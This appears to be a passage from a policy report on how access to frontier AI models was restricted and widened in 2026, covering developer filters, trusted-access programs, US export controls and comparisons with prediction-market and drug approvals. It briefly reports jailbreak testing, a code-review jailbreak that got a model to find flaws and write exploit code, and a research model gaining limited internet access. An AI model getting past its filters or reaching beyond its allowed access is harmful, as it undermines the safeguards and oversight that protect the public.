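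Anthropic cited several tests as evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders it paid to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the filters whatever the request, found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks.

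The evidence has limits. If testers could find a universal jailbreak every 500 hours on average, they would still have about a 14 percent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, and the public will spend far more time trying. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in the hacking tests. The most worrying result came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, whose skilled testers made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt.

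Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely, so it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including that of business customers, for 30 days. This goal is reasonable but weaker than Anthropic's April condition, which it summarized as reliably preventing misuse.

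### What widened and what stayed narrow

| Date in 2026 | The public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview for about 50 organizations |
| June 2 | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview for about 200 organizations |
| June 9 | Fable 5, with filters | Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, with cyber filters lifted |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with filters | Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners |
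| October 6 | Fable 5.1, with filters | Mythos 5.1 for anyone accepted into a three-tier program |
| November | Fable 5.2, with filters | Mythos 5.2 through programs for security and life sciences |

The public got most of Mythos Preview's general ability nine weeks after Anthropic announced it. More than 95 percent of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered the filters, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. A US government order later temporarily suspended access to both models, but the division between them has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same arrangement for version 5.1. The gap can be small even in science. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, while the less filtered Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent.

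Unfiltered access to the models' hacking abilities remained limited to vetted users, though their number grew. Biology was restricted even more tightly. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Mythos-class models were better than specialized models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to lift the biology filters, but not the cyber filters, for a small number of researchers.

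The general release therefore gave more people permission to use the model, while the filters still restricted what they could use it for. Ordinary users lost nothing, since they could still get the answers Opus 4.8 had given them. A filter also limits uses much more directly than a drug label, because doctors may prescribe a drug for uses its label doesn't list.

Anthropic admitted that the filters were broader than it would have liked and would block some harmless requests from legitimate users. It accepted this to release the model sooner, and planned to narrow the filters later.

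### How the trusted access programs work

A trusted access program gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. In April, Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. Organizations then spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security professionals could also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser filters on its Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic extended this program to Mythos models, divided it into three tiers, and moved the Glasswing members into the top one.

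| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test their security, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
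| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must also attest that it has certain security controls, which will become stricter on December 15. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such evidence can instead submit its business registration, certified testers and proof of past work. Applicants for Specialized Access must have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do in the tier below.

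Anthropic alone decides on applications for the first two tiers and reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap on users, all of its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back under the cap.

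This is a large widening. In April, a bug hunter working alone had no way to use a Mythos model, but one with a passport and a paid account can now apply and may get an answer within days. The published criteria also make favoritism harder than it was when Anthropic picked its partners. But the vetting relies partly on what applicants state about themselves, and an attacker with stolen credentials could gain a vetted user's access. The rules against long-lived login keys address the risk of stolen credentials. Life scientists apply through a separate program.

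In August 2026, OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, to its security program, Daybreak, and introduced a new model for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. That model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, arrived on November 5. OpenAI trained it to find and verify exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could strengthen cyberattacks, which Shao (2026) describes in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. These customers needed Red access, a further approval for this model, single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, and the remaining Red customers were to follow, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

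The two programs give private companies unusual power over the security industry. A security firm with access may find flaws that its competitors can't, and Axios reported that vendors were rushing to join. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. Eight months later, the developers still choose the users, except where the government takes part.

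### The tightening of late 2026

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that some headlines confused. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented both measures as first steps toward rules he wants Congress to adopt for the whole industry.

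Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the models already on sale stay available, so the two measures hold the public's permission at its present level. The pause on releases applies the April condition to the next generation, and again Anthropic alone will judge when the filters are good enough. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and it could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with their progress by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

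Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days as a general rule. Either delay would limit access for a developer's own staff, who are the first users, because a model that helps build its successor can have large effects before any customer sees it.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing some development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence about a forthcoming model called Astra. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its internal rules. *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.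 From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also wants to base each step on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

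Required reviews are a real change from GPT-2, when OpenAI chose each step as it went along. Their weakness is that the reviewers work for the same company as the people who want the release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not require approval from anyone outside OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

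### Commercial pressure and rivals

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to release Fable 5 quickly. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, and a week before the release it had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" about the safeguards.

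Both explanations fit the dates, but the broad filters are more informative about how Anthropic weighed its two aims. If it had cared only about sales, it would probably have blocked fewer harmless requests, since blocking them annoys paying customers. If it had put no value on speed, it could have waited until the filters were more precise. Instead, the company released the model quickly, with cautious limits on the questions it would answer.

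Developers can also make money from a restricted model. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 for each million units of text sent to Mythos Preview, compared with $10 for Fable 5. Axios observed that selective access lets developers earn money from hacking abilities while keeping them from most people. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to end a restricted tier, even as commercial pressure pushes them to release general abilities to the public.

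Competition can lead a developer to loosen or tighten its restrictions. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI changed its internal rules to let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The change shows that OpenAI expected pressure to loosen its safeguards, but not that it has done so. A year later, OpenAI seems to have followed a rival's caution. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its own cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, although OpenAI had criticized Anthropic's limits.

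Amodei calls such imitation a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at a leading company spread to others through recruits and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals copy the racing as well as the safeguards, and that Anthropic accepts a short-term disadvantage for safety only some of the time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that Amodei was proposing to set the industry's pace while running the company that was winning.

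The November pause is limited evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, because investors do not seem to have expected it to cost much. The pause came 11 days after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, and the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic was also holding back new models while it already sold one of the strongest. Its own figures put Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on most of the tests it listed. The pressure to lift the pause will be much greater if a rival overtakes Fable 5.2 before the filters are ready.

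## US government review of frontier models in 2026: from voluntary to a condition of release

Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the limits on their own models, but for about four weeks in the summer of 2026 the US government strongly influenced those limits. In this case, the government's own power started narrow and widened. At first the government could test models that developers agreed to share, and within weeks it was deciding who could use them.

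### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for risks to national security. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not released.

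Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what someone who got past the filters could do with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements gave the government access before and after release but did not require it to publish anything about the tests. The published descriptions mention no power to delay or block a release.

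### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", a category based on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government could choose together.

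The 30 days come before the first outside customers get the model, so a model that went through every step could wait well over a month for general release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order also states that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The section therefore creates no licensing power, but it does not forbid departments from using powers they already have, which another clause expressly preserves. A further clause rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer facing a compulsory review could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

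The Congressional Research Service thought the framework might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if the definition was too narrow. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without the framework.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Soon after the June 9 launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, found they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A report of the findings reached senior officials.

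On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. News Times (2026) carried these details from Bloomberg, which had seen the letter. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

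Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for everyone because it could not quickly check customers' nationalities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It wrote that it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

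Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify all of them, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit.

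These tests suggest that the Amazon method gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they don't show that officials were wrong to worry. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress toward a much broader jailbreak, and the US government may have had reasons it did not share. However, officials had published no standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify removing a model, so nobody outside the government could judge whether this one was.

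### Which law the Commerce Department used

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It can impose this requirement through an "is informed" letter, sent in confidence to a single company.

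Lawyers doubted that these powers reached that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, since the customer never receives the program. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Writing in Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

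The department's best argument probably concerns a model's answers. Rozenshtein suggested that some might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build software for cyberattacks. The department could also cite the risk that foreign laboratories would distill the models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. It adds that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, although experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

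These objections seem strong, but they did not help Anthropic get its models back. On June 18, House members wrote to the department asking it to explain its authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to decide. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

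A doubtful legal power can still be an effective threat, because a lawsuit takes months and a company loses customers every day its product is off the market. PredictIt could keep trading while it fought the CFTC because staff had given it about six months to close, but Anthropic had no such grace period.

### How access returned

On June 26 the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on a list attached to a new letter, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Tech Policy Press quotes the wording). Anthropic described the organizations as American and said they run and defend critical infrastructure. The government had restored narrow access two weeks after removing everyone's, and this time officials had approved the list of users.

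The second letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers worldwide on July 1, after 19 days off the market.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that in return it trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

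The department treated these promises as the basis for lifting the controls. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the department's June 30 letter refers to Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and reserves the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Because of the stricter filter, the public's permission to use Fable 5 was slightly narrower in July than on June 9, and it now depended partly on the government.

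Anthropic also continued to coordinate with officials on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of Project Glasswing, including its foreign members, although it no longer needed a license to do so.

### GPT-5.6 and the customers the government approved

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, without a restricted stage. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

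Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo on June 25 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. The preview opened the next day to around 20 companies, all approved by the government (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says more mildly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it had sent officials a list. Altman's memo is probably the better guide to how the arrangement worked, since he was explaining it to the people who had to carry it out.

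OpenAI's own rules did not require a limited preview, because the company had judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, to be below its top level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders of computer systems.

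CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that all three versions of the model would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source, reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead. In a television interview, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune (2026)).

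| Model | Government action | Access during the restriction | General release | What accompanied wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | License requirement for foreign users, June 12 | None | July 1, restored after 19 days | A stricter filter and promises about future models; the department may restore the controls |
| Mythos 5 | The same requirement | None until June 26, then a government-approved list of organizations | None; Anthropic offers it only to vetted users | The same promises |
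| GPT-5.6 | A request to limit the first release, reported June 25 | About 20 approved companies from June 26 | July 9, 13 days after the preview began | More CAISI tests, and changes OpenAI made during talks with officials |

GPT-5.6's restricted release was fairly short, much shorter than the nine weeks for which Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models from the public. A bigger change than the delay was that officials had influenced the choice of customers and the release date, which neither the CAISI agreements nor the June 2 order had given them the power to do.

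### The unpublished framework

The agencies more or less met their August deadline. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not release the document, the tests or a starting date. The next day officials met representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

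*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, is the fullest account of that meeting. It reported that officials showed the details only to the companies that attended. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the framework was. Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, led the work jointly.

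The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Officials told companies that they would not ask for voluntary tests of such models for now, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The exemption makes sense if open models are too weak to be dangerous, as officials may believe. It would be a serious gap if a strong one appeared, because the government could not take that model off the market as it did Fable 5.

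The secrecy drew complaints. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it would judge models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and release date around them, while a newcomer has to guess. Part of the secrecy is defensible, since publishing the hacking tests could help developers train for them and show attackers what officials fear most. That argument doesn't apply to basic procedure, such as who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

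The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a good deal in Britain, where the AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The White House had apparently not published the framework by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since the summer, and without the text, outsiders can't easily tell whether those releases went through the framework.

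### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House denies that it licenses models. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and cited the disclaimer in the June 2 order. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also called its limited preview voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation.

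The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes the opposite view. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article, and his think tank is strongly critical of the administration. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government now in effect sets the standards that models must meet, decides who gets them early and controls when the public does, without a law from Congress that clearly allows this. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, independently reached a similar conclusion. She told Yicai that the arrangement was a soft form of compulsory compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

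For Anthropic's models, the White House's account is hard to defend. From June 12 to June 30, the law required the company to have a license, and Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic could not refuse without risking prosecution. Export law reaches only foreigners, so the company could in theory have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell which customers were American. A developer that checked every customer's passport would be in a stronger position, but few would want to impose that on hundreds of millions of people.

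The White House is right about the law on GPT-5.6, since officials sent OpenAI a request and no published order required it to comply. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best product overnight, and the department could have sent OpenAI a similar letter at any time. Withdrawing a model after launch disrupts customers who have built it into their work, while a short delay before launch mostly means losing new sales. Even a company that expected to win in court might therefore have agreed to wait. No developer appears to have refused, so it is uncertain how officials would respond to a refusal.

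Conner fears that an administration could use this power to punish enemies and reward friends. He notes that the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election. The government did treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, giving it an order instead of a request. But it also restricted OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. The secrecy makes it difficult to rule out favoritism in either direction.

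Between early May and early July, the government went from testing models by agreement to shutting one down and approving another's first customers. Since then its power has narrowed in some respects. No license requirement is in force, as far as the public record shows, and officials have left out open models. But the department can restore the controls on Anthropic with another letter, which is far easier than undoing the CFTC's rule on sports contracts. The government also still helps vet users for the top tier of Anthropic's cyber program.

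Anthropic and Conner disagree with the administration about procedure more than about whether a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants officials to have that power under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address these problems.

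## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI's government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, while Iowa's election market has kept the same limits for 33 years. The table compares these two with the other main cases. Times run from the first permission or, for election contracts, from the CFTC's first refusal.

| Case | What the permission limited | Who could widen it | Who could narrow or end it | Evidence due | Outcome | Time taken |
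|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa's market, 1992 | Traders, stakes, subjects | CFTC staff, on request | CFTC staff | None | Widened, then frozen | 16 months to widen; no change since 1993 |
| PredictIt, 2014 | Traders, stakes, subjects | CFTC staff, on request | CFTC staff, subject to the courts | None | Widened, after a failed attempt to end it | Almost 11 years |
| Box-office contracts, 2010 | Subjects (two films) | Exchanges, by filing | CFTC, Congress | Only the case for approval | Ended | About a month |
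| Election contracts on licensed exchanges | Subjects (the CFTC refused elections) | Exchanges, by filing | CFTC, Congress | None from exchanges | Widened by a court | 12.5 years |
| Sports contracts, 2025 | Very little in practice | Exchanges, by filing | CFTC, Congress, perhaps the states | None | Widened, then partly narrowed | 23 months to a final rule |
| British sandbox | Customers, volume, duration | FCA, on application | FCA; the test also expires | Report within three months of the test | Usually widened for firms that finished | Tests of about six months |
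| Revolut's banking license, 2024 | Deposits | Regulators, on application | Regulators | A list of work to finish | Widened | 20 months |
| Accelerated approval of cancer drugs | Standard of evidence, uses | FDA | FDA, the company | Confirmatory trial by an agreed date | 102 of 166 uses converted, 30 ended | Median of 3.1 years to convert |
| Makena, 2011 | Standard of evidence, uses | FDA | FDA, the company | Second trial | Ended | 12 years |
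| Elevidys, 2023 | Patients, standard of evidence | FDA | FDA, the company | Confirmatory trial | Widened, then narrowed | 12 months to widen, 17 more to narrow |
| Mythos-class Claude models, 2026 | Users, uses | Anthropic | Anthropic, Commerce Department | Anthropic's own condition, with no date | Widened, except for hacking and some biology | 9 weeks to general release |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Users | OpenAI, with officials' approval | OpenAI, Commerce Department | Government tests, with no published standard | Widened | 13 days |

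The sandbox and cancer-drug rows each cover many permissions. Each of the other rows covers a single history, so it can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it happens.

### Permissions that the holder could extend

A permission should widen more easily if its holder can extend it without asking, because only the holder has to be willing. Sports contracts fit this pattern best. The CFTC had little capacity to object to filings one at a time. In its June 2026 proposal, it counted three 90-day reviews of event contracts since 2011. At one of the largest exchanges, the average number of event contracts listed on a given day rose from about 1,600 in April 2025 to 162,000 a year later. Many of these are presumably small variations on each other, so the agency wouldn't need 162,000 separate reviews, but it would still have to be very selective about what it reviewed.

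But exchanges had the right to file for 20 years before it made much difference. A commissioner later disclosed that staff had already drafted an order refusing ErisX's football contracts when the exchange withdrew them. The permission widened quickly only when exchanges were willing to fight refusals and the Commission was no longer willing to issue them.

The box-office contracts are a clear counterexample. Exchanges could have added more of them by filing, but Congress banned them all before any had traded. The first exchange had asked for approval of its contracts instead of certifying them, which gave opponents three months to organize. If it had certified them in March 2010, Congress might still have banned them, but that would have been harder because it would have meant closing a working market.

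The frontier models show that a company that controls access to a technology may not widen it as far as it could. Anthropic chose who could use its Mythos-class models, yet eight months after announcing the first one, it still limits their hacking abilities to vetted users.

### Permissions that belong to one holder

Iowa's letter covers one holder and offers it no route to a larger permission, and it stayed narrow, as one would expect. The lack of a route seems to matter more than the limit to one holder. A restricted authorization in the British sandbox also belongs to one firm, but that firm can apply to have the limits removed, and most of the early holders did so successfully. Revolut took a similar route with its banking license.

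PredictIt fits less well, because it had the same kind of letter as Iowa, yet staff eventually raised its limits. The main difference was probably that a company was earning fees there and pressed for more, while Iowa's operators stopped asking after 1993. Iowa's limits may therefore have lasted as much because no one requested a change as because of the letter's design.

In their work on gradual institutional change, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen use the term "layering" for adding new rules beside old ones, and "drift" for when a rule keeps its wording but changed circumstances alter its effect. They expect both where defenders of the old rule can block its repeal, and drift in particular where officials also have wide discretion in applying it. The 2010 provision on event contracts is a good example of drift. Congress has not changed its wording, which says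 the CFTC "may" act but does not require it to, and there is now a large market in Super Bowl contracts even though the law's sponsor wanted to stop them.

Iowa resembles layering, since licensed exchanges developed around a letter that nobody changed. But the theory's explanation for layering doesn't fit, because nobody was defending Iowa's low limits and staff could have raised them with another letter. The theory also does little to explain sudden changes such as the box-office ban or the order that took Fable 5 off the market in one evening.

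### Evidence due by a date

Accelerated approval sets a due date for evidence and has been used often enough to count the outcomes. Of the cancer uses in the table that had reached an outcome, 77 percent had converted to regular approval. The sandbox also requires a report by a set date, and firms that finish usually get a decision soon afterward. Iowa and PredictIt had no such duty, and their research record had almost no effect on what happened to them.

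A due date makes a decision more likely, but it doesn't ensure the decision comes on time. Accelerated approvals with overdue trials did not lapse, and Makena stayed on sale for years after its second trial failed.

The evidence also does not settle whether regulators will widen or narrow a permission. The FDA widened the permission for Elevidys even though its confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. The most important evidence for narrowing it again came from use of the drug after approval.

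Anthropic attached no date to its condition for a general release and judged its own safeguards, so outsiders can learn very little from the fact that the safeguards passed.

### What research on temporary laws adds

Temporary laws raise a similar question, because they end on a set date unless legislators renew them. Gersen (2007) writes in *Temporary Legislation* that they make up a significant part of Congress's work. Supporters hope that these end dates, set by sunset clauses, will force legislators to look at how a law has worked. But Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

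The American states' experience with sunset laws is also discouraging. Colorado passed one of the first broad sunset laws in 1976, in the hope that regular reviews would eliminate wasteful programs and agencies. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on the effectiveness of these laws as mixed. Enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, and several states repealed or replaced their laws.

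Kysar's argument fits the licensing cases fairly well if one separates the duty to produce evidence from the end date. Accelerated approval has the duty but no end date, so the evidence usually arrives but is often late. The sandbox has both. An end date with no duty to report would probably produce little information, since a firm could ask for more time. The end date is useful mainly because it gives firms a reason to report.

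*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* predicts more specifically that, in its model of Congress, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the permanent policy that returns if the temporary one lapses acceptable, not on the temporary policy itself. Legislators who dislike that permanent policy have to bargain, while those who like it can wait.

This helps explain why the speeds in the table differ so much. While the FDA considered Makena, its owner could keep selling it, so a long procedure did the owner little harm. After June 12, Anthropic would have had no sales of Fable 5 without an agreement with officials, and it reached one within 18 days. A sandbox firm is also badly off if it waits, because it cannot grow beyond its test until it applies.

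The model is limited here because a bill needs the agreement of several people who can each block it, whereas an agency can often act alone. Bargaining power also doesn't show who is right. Anthropic gave way quickly although the legal case against it looked weak, and Makena's owner held out for years even though its drug had failed its trial.

### How growth during a review raises the cost of refusal

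If the fallback lets sales continue, the market may grow while the regulator decides. If monthly volume grows by a share *g* each month, then after a review of *m* months the market is (1 + *g*)^*m* times its original size. At 22 percent a month, a three-month review ends with a market about 1.8 times as large (1.22³).

Macquarie's growth figure of 475 percent a year means a market 5.75 times as large after one year. At a steady rate, that is about 1.5 times as large after three months (the fourth root of 5.75).

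| Growth during the review | Equivalent monthly rate | Size after three months | Size after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent a month | 22 percent | 1.8 times | 10.9 times |
| 475 percent a year | 15.7 percent | 1.5 times | 5.75 times |
| A cap that holds volume constant | 0 percent | No change | No change |

Real markets don't grow this smoothly. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* (2026) puts monthly volume at $955 million in July 2025 and $19.06 billion in July 2026, or growth of about 28 percent a month. At that rate, the market would be 2.1 times as large after a three-month review. But volume peaked in July 2026, during the football World Cup, and then slumped, so a review that began that month might have ended with a smaller market.

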